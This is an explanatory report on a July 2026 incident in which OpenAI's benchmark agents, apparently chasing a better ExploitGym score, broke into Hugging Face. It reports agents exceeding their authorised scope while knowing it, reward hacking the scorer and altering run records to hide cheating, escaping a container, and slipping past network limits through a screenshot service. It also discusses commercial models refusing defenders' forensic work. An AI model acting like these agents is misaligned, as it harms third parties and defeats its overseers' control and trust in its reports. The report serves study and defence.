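Hugging Face used its own AI agents for much of this work. They went through the complete log, put events in order and traced which credentials the intruders had touched. They also picked out technical traces that could reveal the same intruders elsewhere, and separated actions that had done real damage from the rest. The analysis produced about 6,280 groups of related actions. Hugging Face estimates that it took hours instead of the usual days, which is plausible given the amount of reading.

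Investigators could not read much of the traffic at first because the agents had split the stolen data into pieces, scrambled them with a secret key and compressed them. But the key had leaked into the logs. With an AI model's help, the investigators recovered it and decoded the three-quarters of the stolen secrets that a plain search had missed.

This was a strong reason to replace every credential. If Hugging Face had replaced only those it found in the plain search, most of the stolen secrets would have stayed valid. The investigators were also lucky that the agents had handled the key carelessly. An intruder who used strong encryption and kept the key out of the logs would have left a record that nobody could read, even with AI.

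The text that the investigators could read was not always reliable. AI agents write as they work, and Lee says the logs were full of their monologues. An agent may write that it controls a server when it doesn't. During the 2025 espionage campaign, for example, Claude reported credentials that did not work. The Cloud Security Alliance lists such invented log entries among the signs of an attack by AI. To check an agent's claim, an investigator has to find other evidence for it, such as a successful login in the server's records.

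In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described some of the activity as "decoy", which implies that the intruder meant to mislead investigators. Lee thinks the agents produced false evidence unintentionally. His explanation better explains the benchmark code, since agents taking a hacking test had an ordinary reason to have it. iTnews reports that the agents also tried to solve test tasks using Hugging Face's own infrastructure, a route that was too clumsy for any human to have chosen, according to the post-mortem.

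Lee concludes that rebuilding from clean copies is better than reconstructing an attack path that an AI may have partly invented. This is good advice for getting a server back into service, but Hugging Face also had to tell its customers which of their data the agents had read, and it could find that out only by reconstructing the attack.

Outsiders could check part of the investigation because the agents had left many files in public repositories. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* analyses more than 500 of them. When Hugging Face published its timeline on 27 July, noze noted that no independent investigator had confirmed it. HiddenLayer's analysis partly fills that gap, but the public files cannot establish everything the agents did on Hugging Face's private servers.

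### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the logs with leading commercial models, which run on their developers' servers. It had to send them large amounts of real attack code, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests. The July disclosure did not name the models, but the later timeline identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable and said they had "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*).

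The safeguards did not distinguish analyzing an attack from carrying one out. Both involve the same code, and often the same questions about how it works. A safeguard based only on the request cannot reliably tell an investigator from an attacker, because an attacker can also claim to be investigating a break-in. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign got Claude's help by posing as security testers.

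The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had released it on 16 June, less than a month before the intrusion. Hugging Face ran a compressed version, which needs less memory, on its own servers. The team used it to decode the scrambled data and to build tools for browsing the agents' actions. Running the model in-house also kept the logs, which were full of stolen credentials, inside the company. That would have been a good reason to use an open-weight model even if Claude had agreed to help.

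Early news reports gave GLM-5.2 too much credit. Fortune (2026) wrote on 20 July that Hugging Face had used it to combat the attack, and two days later Shen's *China's Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026) credited it with containing the intrusion. But EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) points out that, in Hugging Face's timeline, the security team cut off the agents before using GLM-5.2. The refusals therefore slowed the investigation but did not give the agents more time inside Hugging Face's systems.

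### Whether safeguards hinder defenders

Hugging Face called its experience "the asymmetry problem" because the attacker had no usage policy to follow, while the company could not use the best commercial models to study the attack. SC Media makes the more general point that real evidence consists of malware, suspicious commands and stolen credentials, which a provider is likely to block. A company whose only AI runs on someone else's servers may therefore be unable to examine its own break-in.

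Hugging Face said this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It reported the problem to the providers and advised other companies to have their own model ready.

Later disclosures also make the July intrusion poor evidence that safeguards restrain only defenders. OpenAI had deliberately turned off its usual safeguards for the test. When Hugging Face wrote about the asymmetry, it had assumed that the attacker either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open-weight model without any. OpenAI says in its technical report that the safeguards in its public products would have detected the intrusion as unsafe. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but the ExploitGym results, in which GPT-5.5 made no progress with the standard filters on, support its claim. The concern remains for attackers who use open-weight models, because they can remove the safeguards.

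In *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, Commey (2026) models a broader version of the argument mathematically. If a developer restricts access to a powerful AI model, well-resourced attackers and ordinary defenders will both look for a substitute, such as stolen weights or a similar model from abroad. Commey assumes that each group finds one at its own constant rate, λ, so the average wait is 1/λ and the chance of having a substitute by time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Restriction gives the attackers an advantage if their rate is higher than the defenders'.

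Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for these attackers and 0.70 for defenders, so attackers wait about 1.05 years on average for a substitute and defenders about 1.43. After one year, an attacker has a 61% chance of having one and a defender 50%. Releasing the model to everyone at the start would raise both figures to 100%, which is a bigger gain for the defender.

But opportunistic attackers, a third group, could gain even more. They have little chance of finding a substitute by themselves, so a release gives them almost the full capability at once, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Commey finds that any of the model's four policies, from controlled access to almost unrestricted release, can be best, depending on the inputs. The baseline rates are assumptions, so the model shows which quantities matter but can't establish which policy is best.

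The model fits Hugging Face's case only partly, because the company had access to Claude. When Claude refused one kind of work, the company could download a substitute straight away. It is more useful here to follow Commey's advice and measure separately how much misuse a safeguard deters and how much legitimate work it obstructs. Hugging Face's experience is one clear example of obstruction, but it doesn't show how many attackers the same safeguards deterred.

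Providers can avoid some of this trade-off by checking who is asking. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme lets approved security teams use its models' capabilities for defence. In its 21 July announcement, OpenAI said it had added Hugging Face to the programme, and it invited other defenders to apply. Anthropic had already given selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, but that was for finding and fixing software flaws.

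Such programmes help most if a company joins before it needs them, so that it doesn't have to apply during a break-in. Lee goes further and argues that an exception process is no substitute for a model the company has already tested. OpenAI's programme does not change what Claude will do, and a company that uses the programme for an investigation may still have to send its logs to a third party.

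### How the two companies found each other

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. It could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, and thought the software running the agents had been built for security research, but it did not know which AI model they used. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruders had affected its data.

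OpenAI discovered its part in the intrusion because of a different attack. On 19 July, agents in its research environment used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape an Artifactory container and take over the host machine. In a separate test that day, agents running another unreleased model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's cache, and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI's agents also gained full control of a cluster in the company's cloud.

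A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual requests involving accounts connected with Artifactory. Responders linked the requests to an ExploitGym test but at first saw no connection to Hugging Face. In the early hours of 20 July, the responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had been using to exchange messages.

The responders also traced a file to the account at Organization 1 where the agents had stored material. The account contained Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion. This overlap alone was weak evidence of a link, because unrelated attackers can steal the same credential. But Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account during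 its investigation. Together, these matches left little doubt that both companies were investigating the same agents.

OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were involved and wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". OpenAI did discover the attack on Artifactory itself, but only six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out, and it needed Hugging Face's answer to connect that attack to the breach at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out, since it had already missed the significance of the alerts in June and early July.

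### What Hugging Face could not have learned alone

Hugging Face's records contained clues that pointed to OpenAI, including the server's name, and some of the agents' early requests had come from an OpenAI server. But OpenAI was a customer with ordinary reasons to contact the hub, and these agents routinely worked through other people's accounts and machines. To Hugging Face, an intruder who had broken into OpenAI and was using its server would have looked much the same.

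Only OpenAI's records could show which models had run and that they had been taking a test. Hugging Face had good reason to think an AI agent was carrying out the attack, but it could not rule out that a person had chosen the target and left the rest to the agent, as in earlier attacks. The agents' message board was inside OpenAI's network, where Hugging Face could not see it. Hugging Face's timeline mentioned only an unnamed package proxy as the agents' route to the internet. OpenAI identified the proxy as Artifactory a day later.

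OpenAI's records also have limits as evidence. EconoTimes reports that METR's investigators found small-scale faking of tool calls, the steps in which an agent uses a program, in about 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The reconstruction is most reliable where the transcripts match Hugging Face's logs.

OpenAI and Hugging Face traced the attack to OpenAI four days after the disclosure because OpenAI kept detailed records and asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials. A criminal group would not have done that. Without OpenAI's help, Hugging Face could still have expelled the agents and traced most of their route through its systems, but it might never have learned where they came from.

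The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that Hugging Face had reported a crime by an unknown intruder to the police, and that it was unclear whether the company would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. On his blog, Schneier on Security, Schneier asked why the authorities were not charging OpenAI under the US law against computer fraud, and compared the case to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped from a lab.

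### Corrections to the public accounts

Both companies revised their public statements over the following weeks. On 28 July, OpenAI said the unnamed "pre-release model" was an internal prototype it had never intended to release, and disclosed the four accounts on outside services. The next day, Hugging Face clarified that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised. According to Dubach, the same edit replaced a statement that the agents had taken the test's answers with a weaker one about apparent connections to the benchmarks.

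Forlini writes that Hugging Face made its change "quietly". Dubach does not consider such corrections a failure if they are dated, because readers can then follow what each company knew and when. OpenAI listed its additions under dated headings. Hugging Face keeps its posts on GitHub, which records every edit, so readers can recover the earlier wording if they know to look for it. The timeline's original wording had been public for only two days, but noze's summary still describes the five datasets as holding solutions to the tests. The correction matters because the claim about solutions bears directly on why the agents attacked.

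## What the agents were trying to do

Everyone who investigated the July intrusion agrees that the agents were trying to get a better score on ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark they were taking. They disagree about how breaking into Hugging Face was supposed to help.

In its July timeline, quoted by Schneier on Security, Hugging Face inferred that the agents expected to find ExploitGym's solutions on the hub and broke in to steal them. In August, OpenAI called the intrusion a case of reward hacking, or earning a good score by a route the task's designer did not intend. It agreed that the agents were after solutions, but was more concerned with why its models would behave this way. Wijk and colleagues, who investigated for METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool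 it.

OpenAI's label, reward hacking, covers both stealing an answer and fooling a scorer. The disagreement is about what the agents hoped to find. A hub could make itself a less attractive target by not storing solutions if the agents wanted only those, but that would not have helped much if they were also looking for clues in records of other agents' attempts.

### Why the agents cared about the scorer

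To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to submit its flag, a secret string. Wijk and colleagues report that less than four hours after the main message board started, agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags. They could then calculate the correct flag for any task without attacking anything. They got into Hugging Face's servers two days later, so they did not need to break in to get the flags.

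The agents held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected its second check, in which another AI agent rejects flags captured without using the intended flaw. They called an agent "poisoned" if its record already showed the calculated flag, because they thought the scorer would disqualify it.

They therefore looked for ways to make a cheat seem legitimate. Some agents altered records of their own runs. Others tried to swap the program they had been told to attack for an easier one. A few ended their own runs early to start the scorer, so that the remaining agents could learn about it.

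Hugging Face seemed useful to the agents because it stored records of other AI models' attempts at similar tests, from which they might learn how the scorer judged those attempts. One leading agent also hoped the hub's servers were connected to the programs under attack. It seemed to lose interest when the agents it had sent to look found no connection.

OpenAI's version of the test did not include the second check. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents could have submitted their calculated flags and received a perfect score. If so, the agents broke into another company largely to get past a check they wrongly thought was there.

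The investigators also had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, during the hour when the most new agents joined. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
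| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

When limited to one main reason per agent, the model chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or other attempts for about 30%. These reasons are hard to separate because an agent could use a record of another attempt either to find a solution or to learn about the scoring. Hugging Face's explanation was therefore incomplete but not wrong. The company could see which benchmark files the agents took, but the files alone didn't show whether the agents were looking for answers or for clues about the scoring.

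Many agents had only a vague idea of what they might find. The first agent to run its own code on a dataset worker reasoned that earlier agents' logs might contain something new, and that it had a large budget left.

### How reliable the investigation is

Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received a copy of the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the reasoning agents wrote as they worked. They used these to estimate that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

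Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so nobody could have read them all in six days. The researchers left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attacking agents. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's misleading change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. They noticed no deliberate lies in its reports but could not rule them out, and they did not have time to check the classification of motives in detail.

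The investigation was short, but the researchers ended up with fairly complete records. On their first two visits, they had only about 285 transcripts, which later turned out to cover roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They pointed out the gap, and OpenAI supplied a much larger set. Of 100 board messages chosen at random, they traced 93 to the exact action that sent them and six more to an agent in the set.

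OpenAI still decided which dates and questions the investigation covered, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers also could not rerun the internal research model that drove most of the attack, because OpenAI had withdrawn it. This is a serious limitation, because an agent's written reasoning does not always show why it acts as it does. Running the same model with a clear description of the scorer would have been a good test of whether the imagined check caused the attack.

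METR's explanation is still the best supported of the three. The agents kept working on the scorer for days after they had the flags, and their messages to one another show them assigning that work. The explanation therefore does not depend only on an AI model's reading of their motives.

### Impossible tasks, long runs and training

The scorer would have mattered much less if the agents had been able to solve their tasks. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks in any of its internal tests. Those tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If the 93% counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one:

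(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

Some of the 198 tasks may be very hard rather than impossible, though ExploitGym's designers think more than 198 have no solution of the intended kind. An agent can't easily tell whether a task is impossible or just very hard, but some agents argued convincingly that theirs was impossible. The agent that started the main board concluded that the flaw in its task could not be exploited, because the program discarded the output an attacker would need.

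OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them reason. It had given some models far larger budgets than its customers can use, to measure the most they could do. The effects of difficulty and time are hard to separate, because an agent that solves its task stops, while one with an impossible task continues until its budget runs out. Raftari (2026) argues in *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* that such an agent needs an approved way to finish, such as reporting that it is blocked. ExploitGym rewards only a captured flag, so an agent gets no reward for honestly reporting failure.

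Training had already taught the models that workarounds could earn rewards. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent used a flaw in the test environment to reach the hidden original, copied the code into its answer and received a reward. In another training task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the website offered no way to set it. The agent gave itself administrator rights over the machine, changed the time directly and again received a reward.

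OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that cheating of this kind and attempts to probe systems outside the task had both increased during the runs that produced the internal research model. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data that an agent should not have had, rose sharply. OpenAI had also deliberately trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

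This is good evidence that the habits existed before July. It does not show how much each one contributed, since OpenAI has not published a comparison with a model that had the same abilities but never received those rewards. The instructions mattered too. In a test OpenAI devised after the incident, its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the task when they ran with the instructions and software of its public products. Those results are preliminary, but the difference is so large that training alone can't explain what happened in July.

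### What the agents knew

Wijk and colleagues checked a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts for signs that the agents had mistaken Hugging Face for part of the test, and found none. Agents often wrote that their actions were outside their task. One noted that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

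Other agents' participation seems to have strongly influenced whether an agent joined the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when it began, over 90% quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly. Agents that arrived during the attack joined even faster. Many did work that could not improve their own score, and some knowingly risked failing their own task to get information for the others. The wish for a high score therefore explains why the agents started looking for a cheat, but it doesn't fully explain why hundreds of them kept helping. OpenAI's training of the agents to collaborate is one plausible reason, but METR's investigation did not examine it.

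At least one agent noticed that another was probably uploading malicious datasets through a Hugging Face account, called this malicious activity and decided to stay away. Others took part but set limits. One agent had a key that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It held back on ethical grounds, but continued to use other stolen credentials. Agents made destructive calls to cloud services only as dry runs, which test a command without carrying it out.

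These limits could be odd. One agent found that it could send email from the agents' base machine at Modal, and asked the board whether it should write politely to a dataset's owner to request access. Another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, the manipulation of a person to get into a system. The agent that objected had already found the users' tokens, and it also found the first flaw in the dataset workers, either before or after this exchange.

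No agent warned a person, though a search of all the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. Some thought reporting was not their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone but did not look for one. The investigators found many attempts to get past automatic security checks and very few to deceive people. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out this search too, so it may have missed some cases.

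### Reproducing the first step

An investigation after the fact can't show whether agents would behave the same way again. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, tried to find out by rebuilding reported incidents as offline experiments. Their system, ROGUE-AI, creates two versions of each incident that differ only in the feature that the report blames, which they call the hazard. The effect of the hazard on a model is then

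τ = P(harm, with the hazard) − P(harm, without it)

If τ is above zero, the hazard makes the harm more likely. Across 108 replications of 96 incidents, five current models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. The researchers report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, but this includes cases that worked only with older or weaker models or after changes to the set-up. In the main runs with the five models, the harm occurred at least once in 57 of the 108 replications (53%).

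The experiment on the Hugging Face incident tested only how agents began to coordinate. It used 70 agents based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in separate containers. Half of the agents could not finish their task because they lacked a decryption key, which a note said had gone to another agent by mistake. A line in the configuration listed a shared message board, and no rule forbade using it.

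All 35 agents without a key read the board, and 11 posted requests for their key, the first after 62 seconds. In the control, the same line listed a read-only copy of some files instead. The board was still running, but none of the 70 agents posted on it. A difference this large would arise by chance about three times in 10,000.

The researchers also ran a version with 100 agents and a rule against messaging other workers. Of the 50 agents without a key, 39 posted anyway, so the written rule was not enough to stop them. That share was higher than in the first run, but the rule may not be the reason, because this version also included a sentence about scoring that could have added pressure.

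The experiment supports part of OpenAI's account, that agents with a blocked task will use a shared channel they come across. It is much weaker evidence about motive, because asking another agent for a missing key is reasonable and no agent had to break into anything. The requests achieved nothing, since none of the 233 agents that held keys across the runs ever opened the board.

ROGUE-AI was less successful at reproducing later steps of this kind. It rebuilt three other incidents in which agents had gone beyond their test environment, but no model reproduced the harm, because the rebuilt tasks gave the models no reason to. The July agents had a reason, though a mistaken one, and far more time.

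Most of the other incidents in the collection also differ from the July incident in what the agents understood. The researchers examined 164 harmful runs by two models and found none in which the agent named the hazard before acting. A warning that explained the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for every model they tested. It would probably have helped less in July, because many agents had already written such a warning themselves.

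### Claude models and targets that were real

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. TechSpot reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the break-ins in six of them. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) write in *AI Gone Rogue* that two of the organisations had not noticed the break-ins.

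These models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had set up the outside test environment wrongly, so the models could reach the internet without having to escape. In one case, the made-up target had the same name as a real organisation. In another, according to Raftari, Claude uploaded a malicious package to the Python Package Index, a public site from which programmers download software.

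In September, Anthropic judged the models' behaviour itself to be misaligned. The models had seen evidence that their surroundings were real and had explained it away, which Anthropic calls motivated reasoning. The misconfiguration had at first seemed to explain most of the behaviour, since a model that believes its target is fake has no reason to hold back. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* points out that the September judgement contradicts the company's July explanation. Anthropic also added a fourth incident, from January, which the first review had missed because it left out some of the runs.

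One model, the most recent of those involved, did stop when it realised that its target was real. But Anthropic warned that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*. Google reported that its Gemini model also stopped in three similar incidents, though only after it had got into the real systems.

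The Claude models had been given false information and believed it too readily, while OpenAI's agents knew that Hugging Face was a real company outside their test. More accurate instructions and a correctly isolated environment would probably have prevented the Claude incidents, but OpenAI's agents already had enough information about what they were allowed to attack. Anthropic also found no attempts at concealment in its four cases, whereas some of OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from the scorer.

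METR is also investigating Anthropic's incidents. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks and covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so METR should be able to answer questions about wider patterns of behaviour that it could not answer from the six days at OpenAI.

### What intent tells a defender

The July agents attacked Hugging Face because they believed, on thin evidence, that it might hold something relevant to a test. They had little interest in payment details or customer records, which companies often protect most strongly because a thief could sell them. Companies that plan their security around what an intruder is likely to want cannot easily predict what an agent will mistakenly think they have.

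The intrusion was broad even though the agents' goal was narrow. Two-thirds of the agents in METR's sample sought shared infrastructure or credentials, which are useful for almost any purpose. Until Hugging Face found out what the agents were looking for, it had to assume that they might use everything they had stolen. The motive later helped explain why they had taken so little customer data, but knowing it would not have made it safe to leave any stolen password in place.

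Motive affects who can be deterred. The threat of prison may discourage a criminal, but it does not deter an agent whose run will end in a few days. The same threat can influence how a company trains and tests the agent, if the law holds that company responsible.

### Legal responsibility

The main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who intentionally enter a computer without authorisation. Schneier's comparison with the Morris worm of 1988 helps test whether the law covers OpenAI. An appeals court upheld the conviction of the worm's author, Robert Morris, even though the worm had spread from computer to computer without further direction from him.

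Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers and released it, though he misjudged how much damage it would do. OpenAI, by contrast, told its agents to attack particular programs inside a test and tried to keep them there. The agents knew they had no permission to enter Hugging Face, but the law punishes people and companies, and no court has decided whether an agent's knowledge counts as its developer's.

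Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at the firm Ballard Spahr, think a prosecutor could rely on recklessness instead. One part of the Act covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage as a result. The lawyers argue that it could be reckless to turn off a capable model's safeguards and then run it in an environment with a route to the internet. But in the wording they quote, recklessness applies only to the damage, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

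They also cite a civil case, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, in which a court allowed a claim under the Act over a software update that had unintended effects on a car. But Porsche meant to send the update, just as Morris meant to release his worm, and neither case involved a program that escaped its owner's attempt to confine it.

In Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, President Trump directed the Attorney General to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into computers. The order may make prosecution more likely, but it does not change what a prosecutor has to prove.

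It is easier to argue that OpenAI should have seen the danger. The commentary *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* cites the ExploitGym paper, co-written by OpenAI researchers, which reported in May that agents often captured flags through flaws other than the assigned one. That was a warning about cheating, but those agents were still attacking the test's own programs. OpenAI's own records are stronger evidence. They show that its staff had noticed forbidden internet access in May and let an ExploitGym test continue after the alert of 27 June.

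California's lawsuit takes this approach. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). On that argument, what the agents were trying to do matters less than what OpenAI knew about them and did in response. The company can reply that it had isolated the tests, repaired the server after the July outage and faced flaws that nobody had known about. The court must decide whether those measures were adequate after the warnings in May and June.

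Congress is considering a more direct rule. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, as Transformer reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A company in Hugging Face's position could then seek compensation without showing that the developer intended the attack. If the draft became law, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

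## How the speed and scale compare with an intrusion run by people

Ordinary criminals often get through a network in less time than the agents took in the July intrusion, although most accounts call it an attack at machine speed. The agents were more unusual for how many different things they tried without a person choosing any of them.

### What the recovered log contains

Hugging Face recovered 17,613 actions that took place over almost 108 hours, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July, or about 163 an hour. The rates below are based on the daily counts that noze lists.

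| Day | Recovered actions | Actions per hour | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July (from 02:28) | 3,779 | 176 | 21 seconds |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 47 | 76 seconds |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 320 | 11 seconds |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 162 | 22 seconds |
| 13 July (to 14:14) | 1,130 | 79 | 45 seconds |
| Whole period | 17,613 | 163 | 22 seconds |

At a minute per action, one person would need more than seven working weeks to do as much. Three people working at any one time, day and night, could match the average rate, and six could match the rate on 11 July. With three shifts a day, that means a staff of nine to 18, which a government could easily afford. A commentary in SC Media concludes that no human attacker could keep up such a volume, which is true of one person but not of a team of that size.

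Hugging Face recorded about 17,000 events, but the real number of actions was higher. The company had only its own records and some logs from the agents' base at Modal, so anything the agents did elsewhere could easily be missing. In its first disclosure, it wrote of "tens of thousands of automated actions".

More traces turned up in September. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by researchers from the startup Parse and several AI safety groups, describes over 80,000 pieces of attack code. The researchers reassembled them from almost a million addresses on a public link-shortening service, where each link held a fragment of code and pointed to the next. Hugging Face told them that the code duplicated material it already had, so it would be wrong to add 80,000 to the 17,613. Any total also depends heavily on the unit counted, since a program that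 an agent split across a dozen links could count as one action or as twelve.

The log also combines the work of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack, with an average of only 25 actions per agent over the whole period. The agents must have done more than that, since much of their work happened where Hugging Face could not see it. Still, the number of agents accounts for much of the high hourly rate.

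The number of agents also helps explain why 11 July was so busy. noze interprets the activity as a slow search for a way in, followed by rapid work once the agents had found one. The timing fits this, but Wijk and colleagues report that further batches of agents started on 10 and 11 July, and that many stopped early on 12 July. The daily counts therefore rose and fell partly with the number of agents running.

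### From entry to administrator rights

The agents ran their first confirmed command on a Hugging Face worker at 16:07 on 11 July. By 22:43, 6 hours and 36 minutes later, they had administrator rights across several clusters.

The start time for this figure comes from OpenAI's records and the end time from Hugging Face's. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), a security vendor's summary of Hugging Face's timeline, reports that an agent was probing the cluster from inside as early as 10:10. Counted from then, the climb took 12 hours and 33 minutes. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* also gives about 13 hours, and OpenAI gives "under 13 hours" for a similar period. Six and a half hours is best read as the shortest time the evidence allows.

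Security companies usually measure the speed of human intruders by breakout time, the time from first entry to lateral movement. CrowdStrike (2026), which investigates break-ins for its customers and also advised OpenAI on the July incident, reports that criminal groups averaged 29 minutes in 2025 and that the fastest took 27 seconds. SecurityBrief's *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (2026) adds that the average was 65% faster than the year before, which implies about 48 minutes in 2024. It also reports that one group began stealing data within four minutes of getting in.

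By the same measure, the July agents were slow. According to Intelliway, they first used a worker's stolen cloud credentials from outside at 17:33, 86 minutes after the first confirmed command. That is three times the criminal average. They took another two hours and 20 minutes to gain control of whole machines.

Attackers can also gain administrator rights much sooner. Brucato's *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* describes attackers who took over a company's Amazon cloud account in November 2025. They started with valid credentials left in public storage and used language models to automate parts of the work. The July agents took about 50 times as long to gain administrator rights, even on the shorter estimate.

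The comparison is somewhat unfair to the agents. The average breakout time excludes intruders who got stuck. The criminals CrowdStrike tracked were also using AI more in 2025, so their record isn't purely human. And a criminal who enters a familiar kind of office network with a bought password can follow a routine, while the agents had to work out how an unfamiliar system fitted together. Once the agents had the right credential, they were very quick. Hatagale reports that they gained administrator rights on two clusters within one second of each other.

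CrowdStrike's breakout times also start only once the intruder is inside, so they can't be used to compare speed before entry, where the agents may have had their greatest advantage. A little over 30 hours after finding the 14 user tokens, the agents had discovered three previously unknown flaws in how Hugging Face opened datasets and were running code on a worker. A good human researcher might need days or weeks to do the same or, with luck, an afternoon.

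### Scanners and worms

The attack's rate of actions per hour was not new. ZMap, a free scanner released in 2013, can check nearly every address in IPv4, the internet's older address system, for one type of service in under 45 minutes. It sends more than a million probes a second, which is far more than the total number of actions Hugging Face recovered from the attack.

Worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine, also spread faster than the July agents, which ran code on 41 workers in two days. The Morris worm of 1988, which Schneier on Security compares with the July intrusion, reached several thousand computers in about a day, usually estimated at a tenth of the internet at the time. In 2003, the SQL Slammer worm infected most vulnerable machines within about ten minutes.

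The Morris worm had a few fixed ways to break into a machine, including flaws in two network programs and a list of likely passwords. If none worked, it had nothing else to try. It could not have read a settings file, recognised a password for some other service and gone looking for that service. Its author had made all the choices before he released it, including how often it should copy itself. He had it copy itself too often, so it overloaded many computers.

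The agents could change their approach when something failed. Hatagale describes an early attempt in which an agent created a dataset designed to make the worker fetch data from an internal cloud address. The loader blocked the request, so the agent pointed the worker at files on the worker's local disk instead.

The agents also got around a limit on their internet access with a method few programmers would have planned for. At first, according to Swarm traces, they could fetch web pages but not send data to them. So they fetched pictures from a public screenshot service, giving it the addresses of pages that contained their own code. The service ran the code in its browser to take the picture, and OpenAI found that an agent then read the results from the image. An ordinary scanner would have recorded that sending data was impossible and moved on.

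### Counting decisions

A scanner can send a million probes after one decision by the person who started it. For an agent, it is therefore more useful to count how often it reads a result and chooses what to do next than how many requests it sends.

Nobody has published a count of the agents' decisions. The nearest substitute is Hugging Face's division of the log into about 6,280 groups of related actions. If each group represents one decision, the agents made about 58 decisions an hour. The true rate could be well above or below that, because a group may contain several decisions and a single plan may have produced several groups.

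One example of a human rate comes from the 2025 espionage campaign, in which an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing Claude's findings before approving an attack. At that pace a person makes six to 30 such decisions an hour, so two to ten people working around the clock could match the agents. Both rates are rough, and approving an attack is a weightier decision than most of those in the July log. Still, the comparison suggests that a well-organised group could have made even this number of decisions.

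The agents differed from a group of skilled human attackers mainly in what it took to assemble them. OpenAI started a test and supplied the computing time, and the agents made the decisions. Nobody had to recruit ten specialists who could find flaws in a data loader, understand Kubernetes and write network tools at four in the morning. OpenAI advises defenders to stop assuming that the "attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers" will hold an attack back. This seems to be the best description of what changed, since the number of considered attempts an attacker can make now depends much less on how many skilled people work for them.

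### Many paths at once

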